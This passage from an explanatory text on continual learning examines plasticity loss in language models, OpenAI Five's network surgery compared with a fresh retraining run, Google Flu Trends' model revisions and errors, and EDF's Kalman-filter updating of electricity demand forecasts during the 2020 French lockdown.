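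Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also trained their three smallest models on all eight languages mixed together, so that the data never changed. These models lost plasticity too, though the one with 27 million parameters took 475 billion tokens to become worse than at its first test, compared with 320 billion when the languages alternated. The delay supports Liu and Mou's view that abrupt change is important, but the eventual loss means that a steady environment doesn't protect a model permanently. Research on long pretraining and later fine-tuning also suggests this.

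Ren and colleagues tried to find where in a language model the ability to learn is lost. They trained a model on about 100 million tokens of medical text from PubMed and tested at several checkpoints how fast it could learn something else. Later checkpoints learned mathematics, programming and general question answering more slowly, but their ability to learn more medical text did not decline in the same way. An operator who measures only how well a model learns the kind of data it already receives may therefore not notice the loss until the data change.

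Part of the cause was in the readout, the last layer, which turns the network's internal state into a score for every possible next token. During training, the error signal has to pass back through this layer to reach the rest of the network. If g is the error signal at the output and W the matrix of readout weights, then

R = |Wᵀg|² / |g|²

measures how strongly the layer transmits it. Averaged over the examples of a task, R fell for the three unfamiliar tasks and stayed fairly stable for medical text. When Ren and colleagues put the readout back to its original weights, the model recovered some of its ability to learn, and it recovered more where R had fallen further. The rank correlation between the two was 0.83, where 1 would mean a perfect match in order.

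Resetting one layer is far cheaper than training a large language model again, which may cost millions of dollars each time, according to Dohare and colleagues. But the reset also discards what the readout had learned from the medical text. Ren and colleagues used the reset to locate the problem and do not recommend it for models in use.

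## OpenAI Five: ten months of resumed training against one fresh run

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five players each try to destroy a building in the other team's base. From June 2018 to April 2019, engineers at OpenAI trained a system called OpenAI Five to play it. On 13 April 2019, the system beat the reigning world champions, OG, by two games to none. Whenever the game or the design of the network changed during those ten months, the engineers carried the old weights over and continued training. Afterwards, they trained a second network from random weights under the final conditions, and it became the better player with about a fifth of the computation.

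### A game that kept changing

OpenAI Five learned by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make well-rewarded actions more likely. It played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against earlier ones. Five copies of one network each controlled one hero. Seven to eight times a second, each copy received about 16,000 numbers describing the visible part of the game and chose an action. The reward depended on winning and on intermediate results such as collecting resources.

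The conditions changed for several reasons, according to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019). Valve, the company that makes Dota 2, released a new version about every two weeks, by OpenAI's estimate, and the system had to play the current one for a fair comparison with human players. The engineers had also started with a simplified game and gradually added heroes, items and actions. As they learned what worked, they changed the reward, the inputs and the network.

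Unlike most operators whose environment changes, OpenAI did not have to wait for new outcomes or pay people to label them. The system produced its own training data by playing, so after an update to the game, OpenAI could generate as many games under the new rules as its computers could run. But a network built for one set of inputs and actions does not fit another.

OpenAI (2018) describes training from scratch as its usual practice after each major revision. But a new network would have taken months to reach a high level, and the next change was usually only weeks away. The engineers therefore developed a set of tools, which they called surgery, to convert saved weights into weights for the changed network, so that it plays as well as the old one from the start.

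### Adding an input without changing the output

Suppose that one unit in a network has the inputs 3 and 1, with weights 2 and −1. Its output is

2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5.

The engineers now add a third input, which happens to have the value 7. If they give it a weight of zero, the output is

2 × 3 − 1 × 1 + 0 × 7 = 5,

so the rest of the network receives exactly what it received before. With a random starting weight of, say, 0.5, the output would jump to 8.5. Errors of this kind would spread through the network and make it play badly. Training would then respond with large corrections, which could destroy skills the network already had.

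Training can still change the new weight. If the correct output is 6 and training reduces the squared error with a learning rate of 0.001, each weight changes by 2 × 0.001 × (6 − 5) × its input. The three weights become 2.006, −0.998 and 0.014, and the output rises to 5.118. If the third input stays useful, its weight will keep moving away from zero, as the weight for the rival cart would at the kiosk.

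For a whole network, the requirement is

π_new(E_new(s)) = π_old(E_old(s)) for every state s of the game.

E is the program that turns the game state into a list of inputs, and π is the network that turns those inputs into a probability for each action. The change alters the list, but both versions describe the same game, so the engineers can require the same behaviour in every situation. In October 2018 they used this method to add timers showing when certain neutral creatures and power-ups would appear.

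With thousands of inputs, it is hard to keep track of which weight belongs to which input, especially when a new input in the middle of the list shifts all the later ones. Raiman, Zhang and Dennison (2019), in *Neural Network Surgery with Sets*, automated this step. Their program names every input, traces which weights each one interacts with in the old and new designs, and compares the results. When they added 12 inputs per hero to the network that had played OG, the program could transfer 98.68% of the weights, and it took about 38 seconds to find the connections on an ordinary processor. Raiman and colleagues still describe deciding which parts of a model to keep as a complicated task that takes human labour and expertise.

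### Larger layers and leftover inputs

*Net2Net* (Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens, 2015) introduced the idea of enlarging a network while preserving its behaviour. The method adds a unit by copying an existing one and dividing its outgoing weight between the two copies. If a unit's output is 4 and its outgoing weight is 3, it contributes 12 to the next layer. Two copies with outgoing weights of 1.5 contribute 6 each, so the total is still 12. Identical copies would receive identical updates and stay identical, so an engineer has to add a little noise unless the training method already treats them differently at random.

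When OpenAI's engineers added units to ordinary layers, they gave each new unit random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, which is also how continual backpropagation starts a replacement unit. They couldn't do this in the largest part of the network, an LSTM, which is a layer that keeps a memory of earlier moments by feeding its outputs back into itself. There, a new unit's outgoing weights are also incoming weights for other units. Setting all the new weights to zero would have kept the new units identical forever, and random weights of normal size would have disturbed the old units.

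On 26 August 2018, three days after the system's second defeat at The International, the main annual Dota 2 tournament, OpenAI's engineers doubled the LSTM from 2,048 to 4,096 units. The whole network grew from 44 million to 157 million weights. They gave the new weights small random values, choosing the largest scale that did not noticeably lower the system's skill rating. The larger network behaved only approximately as the smaller one had, and the engineers had to rely on the rating to judge whether the approximation was good enough.

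Some changes to the architecture began with people watching games. The system often placed wards, which let a team see part of the map, in the direction the hero was walking. One output of the network determined both where to walk and where to place a ward, and the engineers suspected that training had devoted it mainly to walking. OpenAI reports that they split this output into two copies with the same weights, which behaved identically at first but which training could then adjust separately.

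Removing an input is harder than adding one, because deleting an input with a nonzero weight changes the network's output. Most removals were therefore not possible with surgery. The log of changes includes a few deletions of obsolete inputs, but many others stayed in the network with a constant value.

An input left over from an abandoned experiment turned out to weaken the network's play. A setting called team spirit determines how much of each hero's reward is shared among the five. For a short time, the engineers varied it at random between games and gave the network its value through a table with 128 numbers per entry. When they dropped the experiment, they could not easily remove this input, so they fixed it to one entry. A team member debugging a failed surgery later replaced the 128 numbers with zeros, and the altered network won about 55% of its games against the unaltered one.

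Berner and colleagues believe training missed this improvement because it led to more wins but about the same reward, and training optimized only the reward. They could not explain why setting these numbers to zero helped when changing them randomly always made the network worse.

### Restarting slowly

Even with suitable weights, the engineers could not resume learning immediately, because the Adam optimizer relies on running averages of past gradients, and these did not fit the changed network. They therefore set the learning rate to zero for the first several hours after each surgery. During this time, the system played games and Adam updated its averages, but the weights stayed fixed. This also gave the mix of games time to settle before learning began.

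The older versions that served as opponents also needed surgery, because they had to play the current game. Their weights never changed again, so surgery that made them play worse would have permanently weakened them as opponents.

New game versions often needed no special treatment, since the old network played well enough under the new rules to adapt. New actions could cause more trouble. Buyback, for example, lets a player pay to revive a dead hero immediately. A hand-written rule had decided when to use it, and at first the network was worse at this than the rule. When the engineers gave the network control all at once, both teams in the training games misused buyback, and the system started to adapt its whole strategy to such games. It would probably have recovered, but only after relearning much of what it had known.

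The engineers therefore slowly raised the share of games with such changes from 0% to 100%, much as Liu and Mou later did with task sampling. If the skill rating fell, they went back to a checkpoint and tried again more slowly. They also had to undo many attempts at surgery. Because of reverts and restarts, the ten months included only 180 days of training.

### Who decided, and on what evidence

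The people who built the system also monitored and changed it. Two of them, Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor, set the direction of the research. For everyday decisions, the team relied on TrueSkill, a rating calculated from wins and losses. A random player has a rating of 0, and a side rated about 8.3 points above its opponent wins 80% of games. The version that beat OG had a rating of 254. A group of computers constantly tested the newest weights against reference versions of similar strength and produced a new rating about every two hours.

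This rating favoured newer versions because every version played the current game, even if it had trained on an older one. OpenAI (2019) acknowledges this bias in its comparison, in which the final system beat the August 2018 version in 99.9% of games. Most reference opponents were also earlier versions of the same system. A rising rating was therefore good evidence that a surgery had not done much damage, but it could not show whether a network trained from scratch would have been better.

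The engineers made some decisions for reasons unrelated to the rating. Until August 2018, each hero in OpenAI's matches had its own invulnerable courier, a unit that delivers items, while in the normal game a team shares one courier that can die. The extra couriers let the system attack almost constantly, and many observers felt this was no longer the real game. Less than a week before the matches at The International, the engineers switched to a single courier, although they expected the system to play worse for a while. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) gives community feedback as the reason. The system lost both matches, but OpenAI did not think the new courier rule was responsible.

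In the last days before those matches, the engineers also kept changing the learning rate by hand, hoping for a sudden improvement. Berner and colleagues list this among their "bloopers" and conclude that human intuition under time pressure is a poor way to choose such settings.

OpenAI moved OpenAI Five to the current version of Dota 2, 7.21d, eight days before the match against OG. A fresh network would have needed about two months of training, so resuming was the only option fast enough, whether or not it was the best way to train a strong player.

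In other cases, the team limited which heroes the system played. Dota 2 had 117 heroes at the time, and OpenAI Five played at most 18 of them in public. When version 7.20 significantly changed the abilities of a hero called Lich, the team removed him and went into the final match with 17. It also spent several weeks training the system with up to 25 heroes. The system reached about the 95th percentile of human players with the added heroes and was still improving, but too slowly to reach professional level in time.

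OpenAI had not investigated the cause. It suggested that the network might be too small, or that the new heroes might need more suitable opponents or more time. In small experiments that started from random weights, training with 80 heroes was only about 20% slower than with 17. Those runs covered only early learning and don't show whether adding heroes late was the problem, but they make it less likely that the number of heroes alone was the cause.

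### The fresh run

On 18 May 2019, after retiring OpenAI Five, the team began training a new network, called Rerun, from random weights. Rerun used the final game version, inputs and architecture from the beginning.

| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Random weights, June 2018 | Random weights, May 2019 |
| Game | Several versions, ending with 7.21d | 7.21d |
| Network | 43 million weights, growing to 159 million | 159 million weights |
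| Training settings | Many changes, some of them experiments | Four settings changed on a simpler schedule |
| Training time | 180 days over ten months | About two months |
| Computation | 770 petaflop/s-days by the match against OG | 150 petaflop/s-days |

A petaflop/s-day is the work that a computer doing a million billion operations per second completes in a day. The figures cover only the work of adjusting the weights, which made up roughly 30% of the cost. Most of the money went to playing the games and running the rest of the system.

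Rerun eventually won more than 98% of its games against the final version of OpenAI Five. The engineers then stopped the run, although its rating was still rising, because they had wanted only to confirm that their final code could reproduce the old system's strength. Berner and colleagues give two end dates for the run, 12 June in the main text and 12 July in an appendix. The July date fits their statement that the run took two months and their record of a settings change on day 42.

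### Why the comparison is uneven

Berner and colleagues conclude that the resumed system plateaued at a lower skill level than a fresh network could reach. Ordinary variation between runs is unlikely to explain the gap. In four small runs with identical settings, the ratings differed by only about two points, while a 98% win rate implies a gap of well over eight. But the two networks differed in much more than their starting weights, so we cannot tell from this result how much of the gap came from resuming training.

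Rerun benefited from what the engineers had learned in the first run. They had tested changes to many hyperparameters (training settings such as the learning rate) on OpenAI Five, because separate experiments were too expensive. Some changes went badly, and the engineers reversed them. During Rerun they changed only four hyperparameters, on a schedule based on these lessons. A network started fresh in June 2018 would have gone through the same trials.

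Rerun also trained entirely on the version of the game in which the two systems met, whereas OpenAI Five had trained on that version for less than three weeks. OpenAI Five had developed its early strategies under different rules, with a smaller network and fewer inputs. Properly testing the effect of the starting weights would have required training a fresh network on the same sequence of game versions, or comparing the two systems after OpenAI Five had played the final version for much longer.

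Some differences favoured OpenAI Five over Rerun. When the engineers stopped Rerun, its learning rate was still five times the final value in OpenAI Five's training. They had planned to lower it further, which usually makes a network somewhat better. The order of the earlier changes may also have helped OpenAI Five. Divine Rapier is a powerful item that drops when its owner dies, so an enemy can pick it up. When it was available from the start of a fresh run, the system's rating began to fall as it learned to use the item, whereas the rating kept rising when the item was banned. OpenAI Five received the item only in November 2018, after the engineers had set team spirit to its maximum, and showed no such decline. Berner and colleagues suspect that when the heroes do not fully share rewards, the item makes those rewards too variable for the system to predict.

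It is still unclear why OpenAI Five levelled off. It may have lost plasticity, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection* (Nikishin, Oh and colleagues, 2023) shows that a reinforcement learning system can also stall because it fails to explore. The surgery was not necessarily the cause. When Chen and colleagues widened an image classifier and continued training it, the network reached the same final accuracy as one of the same size trained from random weights. But they changed the network only once and kept the same images, whereas OpenAI's engineers made many changes to a system whose task also kept changing.

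### What surgery saved

Berner and colleagues still consider surgery worthwhile for a project of this kind. Training a new network for two months after each of about twenty major changes would have taken 40 months instead of ten. They call this comparison naive and add that they would probably have made fewer changes in that case. The number of changes is also uncertain, because the text of their paper mentions over twenty surgeries, but its dated log of successful surgeries and major game changes has only 15 entries, which would make 30 months. But Rerun took two months with the benefit of all the earlier lessons, and the first fresh networks would have needed longer to reach the same level.

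Surgery also meant that the engineers always had a skilled player on which to test their next idea. Some items matter only in games between strong players, so the engineers would have had to train a fresh network for weeks before they could tell whether such an item worked as intended. With OpenAI Five, they could add the item, watch the rating and undo the change if necessary.

This advantage disappears when people know the final environment from the start. Berner and colleagues see little need for surgery in that case, and say they would have had no reason to begin with a different version of the game. In 2018 nobody had the final version, the final inputs or the training schedule, and the engineers worked out the last two by training OpenAI Five. OpenAI Five had used 820 petaflop/s-days by its shutdown on 22 April 2019, and Rerun brought the total to 970. Twenty fresh runs as efficient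 as Rerun would have used 3,000.

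## Google Flu Trends: new search terms, new model, closure

Google Flu Trends was a free service that estimated levels of flu-like illness from people's Google searches. Google launched it in November 2008, revised the American model in 2009, 2013 and 2014, and stopped publishing estimates in August 2015. OpenAI could generate new training games on its own computers after each change to Dota 2, but Google's engineers had no comparable source of data. In the United States, they could check an estimate only a week or two later, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, published figures from doctors.

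### From 50 million search terms to one number

Google built its model to predict the CDC's figure for the percentage of doctor visits made by people with an influenza-like illness, meaning a fever with a cough or sore throat. This percentage differs from the number of infections because it also depends on how readily people with flu go to a doctor.

In *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009) describe how they chose the search terms. They took 50 million of the most common queries in the United States and calculated each one's share of all searches in each region each week. For each query, they fitted a model with that share as its only input to 96 weeks of CDC figures, then correlated the model's estimates for another 32 weeks with the actual figures. Four such splits of the data in each of nine regions gave 36 correlations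 per query, and they ranked the queries by the average.

This procedure used no medical knowledge, but the top queries on the list were about flu symptoms, remedies, complications and related illnesses. Queries further down covered topics such as high school basketball, which has the same season as flu. Ginsberg and colleagues added up the fractions of the highest-ranked queries and found that the sum of the first 45 predicted the held-out weeks best. Performance dropped steeply when they included the 81st query, "oscar nominations".

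The final model was

logit(P) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(Q) + ε,

where P is the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness, Q is the share of searches that used any of the 45 queries, and ε is the error. The logit of a share p is ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. Training set only two numbers, β₀ and β₁. People fixed everything else, including the list of queries and the decision to add them together. As with the transplant model, refitting gives the same result as starting again.

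The estimates had a mean correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures over 42 later weeks not used in the selection or fitting, and they were available within about a day. Ginsberg and colleagues warned that panic among healthy people, or an event such as the recall of a popular cold remedy, could increase searches without any increase in illness.

### The first wave of swine flu

Google's first large error was an underestimate. In spring 2009, a new H1N1 influenza virus (swine flu) spread from Mexico to the United States. Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013), in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, compared Google's estimates with official figures for ten flu seasons. From May to August 2009, the national estimates stayed below the level expected without an epidemic. At the peak in New York City, 14.3% of emergency department visits were for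 flu-like illness, while Google's estimate for the state reached 1.4%. Public health officials noticed the mismatch with their local data almost immediately.

*Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), a study of the swine flu pandemic by Google and CDC staff, offers several possible reasons. Cook and colleagues found that people searched less for complications such as bronchitis and pneumonia than they had in earlier outbreaks of the same size, and these made up a large part of the searches the model counted. The virus also arrived in spring, and people may use different words when they fall ill in warm weather. The training data covered only seasonal flu.

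The correlation between Google's estimates and the official figures was a poor guide to the size of the error. In New York City, the two series rose and fell together fairly closely (R² was 0.78, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship). But when the official figure rose by one percentage point, Google's estimate rose by only about 0.05 percentage points.

### September 2009: new terms in the same equation

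On 24 September 2009, Google replaced the model. The engineers kept the equation but selected a new set of search terms and refitted the two weights, adding data from the first months of the pandemic. Cook and colleagues counted about 160 queries in the new model and about 40 in the old one, with only 11 appearing in both.

| Share of the model's search volume | Original | Revised |
|---|---|---|
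| Complications and their symptoms | 48% | 17% |
| Flu symptoms, general and specific | 8% | 69% |

The revised model matched the first wave closely, with a correlation of 0.945 compared with 0.290 for the original, but the engineers had trained it on that wave, so the match was not a test. Most of the second wave, in autumn, was not in the training data. For that wave the revised model's correlation was 0.985, and Olson and colleagues report that it estimated a peak of 7.1%, close to the CDC's 7.7%. The original model would have put the peak at only 4.3%, according to Santillana, Zhang and colleagues (2014) in *What Can Digital Disease Detection Learn from (an External Revision to) Google Flu Trends?*

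Refitting the two weights, β₀ and β₁, would have stretched or shifted the estimates but hardly changed how well they followed the ups and downs of the official figures. In the first wave, estimates from the old terms followed them badly, so the model needed different terms. In autumn, the old terms had a correlation of 0.916 and mainly gave estimates that were too low, which a refit might have largely corrected. Google changed the terms and the weights together and did not publish a comparison that separates the two effects.

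### Two winters of overestimates

Cook and colleagues describe the September 2009 revision as a planned annual update and say that Google would continue to update the model every year. But Copeland, Romano and colleagues write in Google's later account, *Google Disease Trends* (2013), that it was the only update between 2008 and 2013. They write that the team evaluated the model after every season and left it unchanged because it was performing well.

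That judgement depended on how the team measured errors. Copeland and colleagues give the largest national error before the 2012–13 season as 1.13 percentage points, in the week starting 1 January 2012, when the estimate was 2.86% and the CDC's figure was 1.74%. In proportional terms, the estimate was nearly two-thirds too high. *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) points out that proportional errors would have revealed the problem a year before it became widely known. From August 2011 to September 2013, Google's estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks.

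The error became obvious the following winter. For the week starting 13 January 2013, Google estimated 10.56% and the CDC reported 4.52%. *Nature* reported the discrepancy the next month. Olson and colleagues calculate that, over the whole season, Google's estimate of illness above the normal baseline was 2.68 times the official one. Copeland and colleagues say they cared more about when a season started and peaked than about the number of cases, but the model indicated the start of the epidemic eight weeks early and the peak three weeks late.

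### One number for several causes

Google blamed heavy news coverage of a severe flu season, which, according to Copeland and colleagues, led worried people to search for flu terms. The system had detectors that removed sudden spikes in searches, but the engineers had designed them for surges of three to seven days, and this one lasted most of the season.

Lazer and colleagues doubt that the news was the main cause. Google supported its explanation with a chart of news coverage and errors, but the coverage data seem to begin only in 2010, so they omit the bird flu scare of 2005–06 and the swine flu pandemic. Coverage was probably at least as heavy in those periods, and the 2009 model did fairly well. However, the engineers had trained that model on data from both periods, which weakens this objection. A better objection is that the proportional errors were already large in 2011–12, before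 coverage surged.

Lazer and colleagues suspect that changes to Google's own search engine were at least partly responsible. Google reported in June 2011 that it was suggesting additional related searches, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever or cough. Both changes could have led people to make more flu-related searches even if no more of them were ill. Searches for flu treatments and for how to tell a cold from flu rose and fell with the model's errors, but this evidence is also circumstantial. Google had the search logs needed to examine both explanations, but its published account does not discuss changes to the search engine.

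Refitting could not settle the question or fix the error, because the model's only input was the total, Q. If 600 of every million searches used the selected terms, the model gave the same estimate whether all 600 came from ill people or half came from healthy people who had read the news or clicked on a suggested search. News coverage and changes to the search engine were missing inputs, as the rival cart was in the kiosk example.

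### Retraining compared with a different model

Giving each search term its own weight helps if unwanted searches affect some terms more than others. News coverage might lead many healthy people to search for "is flu contagious", but fewer of them will search for "expectorant", a type of cough medicine. A model that adds all the terms together cannot use this difference.

Copeland and colleagues compared several models on five weeks of the 2012–13 season. One was the existing model, retrained on data from 2003 to 2012. Two others, the lasso and the elastic net, fit a separate weight to each search term and penalize large weights, so unhelpful terms have little or no influence.

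| Model | Estimate for the week of 13 January 2013 | Average error over the five weeks, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Model in use | 10.56% | 4.6 |
| Same model, retrained | 8.21% | 2.4 |
| Lasso | 6.88% | 1.9 |
| Elastic net | 5.82% | 1.1 |
| CDC's figure | 4.52% | |

Retraining removed about half of the error, and the elastic net removed about three-quarters. Skipping the annual updates therefore seems to have made the estimates much less accurate, but annual updates alone would still have left the January estimate nearly twice as high as the CDC's figure. Five weeks are very little evidence, especially because the team chose them after the failure.

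Santillana and colleagues tested a similar idea over four years. They took the 100 search terms that had correlated best with the CDC's figures up to March 2009, gave each its own weight, and refitted the weights every week with the latest official data. They left in terms such as "harlem globetrotters" and "college basketball standings" and let the algorithm weight them. In the 2012–13 season, their model's typical error (root mean square) was 0.9 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for Google Flu Trends. The model still estimated the peak at 7.7% when the CDC reported 6.1%, but it began to correct itself two weeks later, when the official figure came in and refitting changed the weights of dozens of terms.

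Frequent refitting worked better in Santillana and colleagues' model than in Google's because the weights could express more. But they changed the architecture and the updating schedule together, so their result does not show how much each change contributed. They also ran the model on past data, so nobody had to rely on its estimates at the time.

### What Google changed in 2013

Google announced its next revision on 29 October 2013 and applied it to estimates from 1 August. Google's accounts of what changed conflict. Copeland and colleagues describe two improvements, the elastic net and a separate measure of news coverage that reduces the influence of certain searches when flu coverage is heavy. These would be a new architecture and a new input, respectively. Weiss (2013), in *Google Refining Flu Spread Methodology as Flu Season Approaches*, quotes the announcement, which mentions only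 the use of peak estimates from the 2012–13 season. A year later, the Google engineer Christian Stefansen (2014), in *Google Flu Trends gets a brand new engine*, called the 2013 version a retrained model that still used the original method. If he was right, the revision changed the weights and perhaps the terms, but not the architecture.

The new model's errors were smaller. Stefansen says it performed within its historic range in 2013–14. Lazer and colleagues found its estimates were about 12% lower than the old model's in the six weeks for which they had both. The new model still overestimated flu in 23 of 31 weeks, and its peak was about 30% above the CDC's. Lazer and colleagues could not tell whether the engineers had found a better relationship between searches and illness or had simply lowered every estimate. If the engineers had only reduced the influence of searches during heavy news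 coverage, the model might underestimate a severe epidemic that was also widely reported.

### Forecasts from old official figures

Google Flu Trends was useful because it was faster than the CDC. But the CDC's latest published figure, usually about two weeks old, can also serve as an estimate for the current week, without any search data. Flu levels tend to change gradually, so this is a serious alternative.

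In all three weeks for which Google's own comparison includes a figure from two weeks before, repeating that earlier figure would have beaten every model Google tested. For the week of 13 January 2013, the earlier figure was 4.65%, which was 0.13 points from the correct value, while the elastic net missed by 1.3 points. The test somewhat favors the repeated figure, because flu had already passed its peak by then and the CDC sometimes revises its figures after publication. Repeating an earlier figure works worst when an epidemic is growing quickly, which is when health officials most need a warning.

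Lazer and colleagues used a slightly more flexible version,

flu(t) = α + β × flu(t − 2),

where flu(t) is the CDC's percentage in week t. They also built a model from several older CDC figures and the time of year. Before the 2013 revision, that second model was clearly better than Google's. In their test period, its average error was 0.311 percentage points, compared with 0.486 for Google Flu Trends. In the first 30 weeks after the revision, Google's average error was 0.211 and the second model's 0.233, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After years of work on search data, Google's model was about as accurate as a formula based on official figures alone.

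*Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, by Katsikopoulos and colleagues (2022), reaches a similar conclusion with an even simpler rule, which predicts that this week's percentage will equal the most recent one available. The rule was more accurate than Google Flu Trends.

Search data could still be useful. When Lazer and colleagues combined Google's estimate with older CDC figures, the time of year and Google's own recent errors, the average error in 2013–14 fell to 0.085. With only 30 weeks of national data, even this improvement was not statistically significant, but it was significant across the ten federal health regions. Including the recent errors helped because Google's mistakes persisted. On 13 January 2013, an analyst could have known that the estimate for two weeks earlier was 3.97 points too high. Subtracting that from the new estimate gives 6.59%, which is still too high,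 but by only about a third as much as the original estimate.

### Official data become an input

Google made a change of this kind on 31 October 2014. Until then, its engineers had used CDC data only to train the model between seasons. Stefansen announced that the new American model would also take in CDC data during the season, as the best methods in the research literature did. This changed the model's inputs, architecture and weights. The model could now use the CDC's reports to correct a persistent overestimate within weeks, whatever had caused people to search more.

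The new model ran for one flu season. In 2015, Yang, Santillana and Kou published ARGO, short for "autoregression with Google search data". It uses past CDC figures and individual search terms as inputs and refits its weights every week. They found it more accurate than the earlier models based on Google searches, including Google's latest version, although they had only the search data that Google made public.

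### Who could see the search terms

Google's engineers chose the search terms and decided when to revise the model, though they consulted health officials. CDC employees co-wrote the 2009 and 2011 papers, and Copeland and colleagues mention regular meetings with officials during development. Santillana and colleagues note that the head of the CDC's flu surveillance team told *Nature* she looked at the service "all the time". But none of these accounts describes health officials choosing terms or deciding when to revise the model.

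Google never published the full list of terms. Olson and colleagues write that this made it difficult to find the causes of the errors or to recommend improvements. Lazer and colleagues found that a published file labelled as the 2009 model's estimates for earlier years contained the 2008 model's estimates instead. They could confirm this only with an old copy of the website in the Internet Archive. They tried without success to reach Google through its feedback form, the contact given in its paper and the individual engineers.

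Google kept the model's search terms secret partly because Copeland and colleagues expected that publishing the whole list would make the model useless. After a newspaper printed one of the terms in 2008, they had seen searches for it increase immediately. Google also wanted to protect the secrets of its search engine from competitors and marketers, according to The New York Times' *The New Thing in Google Flu Trends Is Traditional Data* (2014). Neither reason rules out a confidential review by outside experts, and in the same article Lazer asked to see at least some of the terms.

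The CDC kept its own reporting network running, which limited the damage from the secrecy because other people could discover the errors and use better figures. Stefansen suggested that the service could be especially helpful in countries without official flu tracking, but nobody there would have had the figures to show that an estimate was twice as high as it should be.

### The end of public estimates

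Google's *The Next Chapter for Flu Trends* (20 August 2015) announced that the company would stop maintaining its own flu website. It would instead give the search data to the CDC, Columbia University and a group at Boston Children's Hospital and Harvard, so that they could build their own models. MobiHealthNews' *Google Flu Trends website shuts down* reported Google's statement that the decision did not reflect a lack of confidence in the data's accuracy.

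Google withdrew the Flu Trends model from public use but kept the search data, its main input, available. This left the choice of model to specialists in infectious disease. HealthMap, a disease-tracking project at Boston Children's Hospital, then combined Google's data with CDC figures, medical records and symptom reports from volunteers. HealthMap says the combination can produce more accurate estimates than any of these sources alone.

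## French electricity forecasting during lockdown and the energy crisis

An electricity company can compare a forecast of demand with the actual demand a day later, whereas Google had to wait a week or two for official figures to check a flu estimate. When France went into lockdown in March 2020, researchers at Électricité de France (EDF), the country's main electricity provider, could therefore test many ways of correcting one model on the same shift in demand, with a new demand figure every half-hour.

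Electricity storage is limited, so supply has to match demand at all times. *Combining Weather Forecast Aggregation and State-Space Models* (2026) explains that suppliers such as EDF mainly need forecasts for the next day, when they trade on the market. The grid operator, RTE, also needs forecasts for the next few minutes and hours.

### Why the forecasts failed in March 2020

EDF's main forecasting tool is a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up the separate effects of weather, calendar and recent demand. *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020) reports that such models usually have errors of about 1% in forecasting French demand. The errors rose to about 5% in the first weeks of lockdown, and experts had to correct the forecasts by hand.

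The model's weather and calendar inputs for a Tuesday in late March 2020 looked like those for any other spring Tuesday, but demand was much lower because nonessential businesses had closed and people were staying at home. This was a concept shift, because the relationship between the inputs and demand had changed. The model had no input for whether people had gone to work.

The model's inputs included demand on the previous day and a week earlier, so it received some information about the drop. But it had learned from past data how demand changes from one day of the week to the next, such as the rise from Sunday to Monday. During lockdown, every day looked much like a Saturday. When Obst and colleagues let all the model's coefficients adjust, only those for past demand changed noticeably. Among the working days, Monday's coefficient fell the most.

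### Ten numbers instead of a new model

A GAM has the form

demand = constant + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + random error,

where each f is a smooth curve fitted to past data. The curve for temperature, for instance, is high in cold weather, when electric heaters are on. Obst and colleagues fitted 48 of these models, one for each half-hour of the day, to data from January 2012 to August 2019.

They advised against training from scratch on so few days of lockdown data. In their main approach, they kept the curves fixed, rescaled them and gave each one an adjustable multiplier:

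demand = θ₀ + θ₁ × f₁(x₁) + θ₂ × f₂(x₂) + … + random error.

This left about ten numbers to adjust for each half-hour. A Kalman filter, an algorithm for tracking quantities that change over time, updates these numbers once the day's actual demand is known. This updating is a small-scale form of resumed training because each update starts from the latest values and uses one new observation.

### A confident estimate learns slowly

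The Kalman filter also keeps a measure of its uncertainty about the current estimate, the variance P. For a single number, each update consists of three calculations:

gain = P / (P + R)

new estimate = old estimate + gain × error

new P = P − gain × P + Q

R is the variance of the noise in one observation, and Q is the variance people assume for the day-to-day change in the true value.

Suppose P is 0.01, R is 1 and the latest forecast was wrong by 10. The gain is 0.01/1.01, so the estimate moves by only about 0.1. If someone who knows that conditions have changed resets P to 1, the gain is 0.5 and the same error moves the estimate by 5.

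When Q is zero, P shrinks with every observation. A P of 0.01 means that the estimate carries as much weight as 100 past observations, and resetting P to 1 reduces that weight to a single observation. The table shows how much error remains if the true value suddenly falls by 10 and stays constant, without noise.

| Setting | After 1 update | After 7 | After 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P = 0.01, Q = 0 | 9.9 | 9.3 | 7.7 |
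| P reset to 1, Q = 0 | 5.0 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| Q = 0.01 every day (P stays near 0.105) | 9.0 | 5.0 | 0.5 |

The drawback of fast learning is that the filter responds to one unusual day as it would to a lasting change. With P at 1, a public holiday missing from the calendar could also move the estimate by 5.

### Results before and during lockdown

Obst and colleagues tried four versions of the filter. In the static version, Q is zero. In the dynamic version, a program searched for the values of Q that best explained the pre-lockdown data. The other two versions added a "break" to these, in which the researchers raised the uncertainty of every multiplier on 16 March 2020, relative to R, by the same amount as in the example. Lockdown officially began at midday on 17 March, but behaviour had already changed the day before.

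They compared the filters with several other methods. ARIMA predicts demand from its own recent values, and they also used it to correct the GAM's errors. Exponential least squares refits the multipliers every day, giving older days less weight. Fine-tuning starts from the old coefficients and adjusts all of them, including the shapes of the curves, with a limited number of training steps on lockdown data. The table gives average errors as percentages of actual demand.

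| Method | 1 September – 15 March | 16 March – 15 April | 16 April – 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA alone | 4.10% | 5.44% | 5.59% |
| GAM, not updated | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| GAM with ARIMA | 1.34% | 4.28% | 2.65% |
| Exponential least squares | 1.26% | 3.94% | 1.97% |
| Static filter | 1.38% | 4.81% | 2.85% |
| Static filter with break | – | 2.79% | 1.59% |
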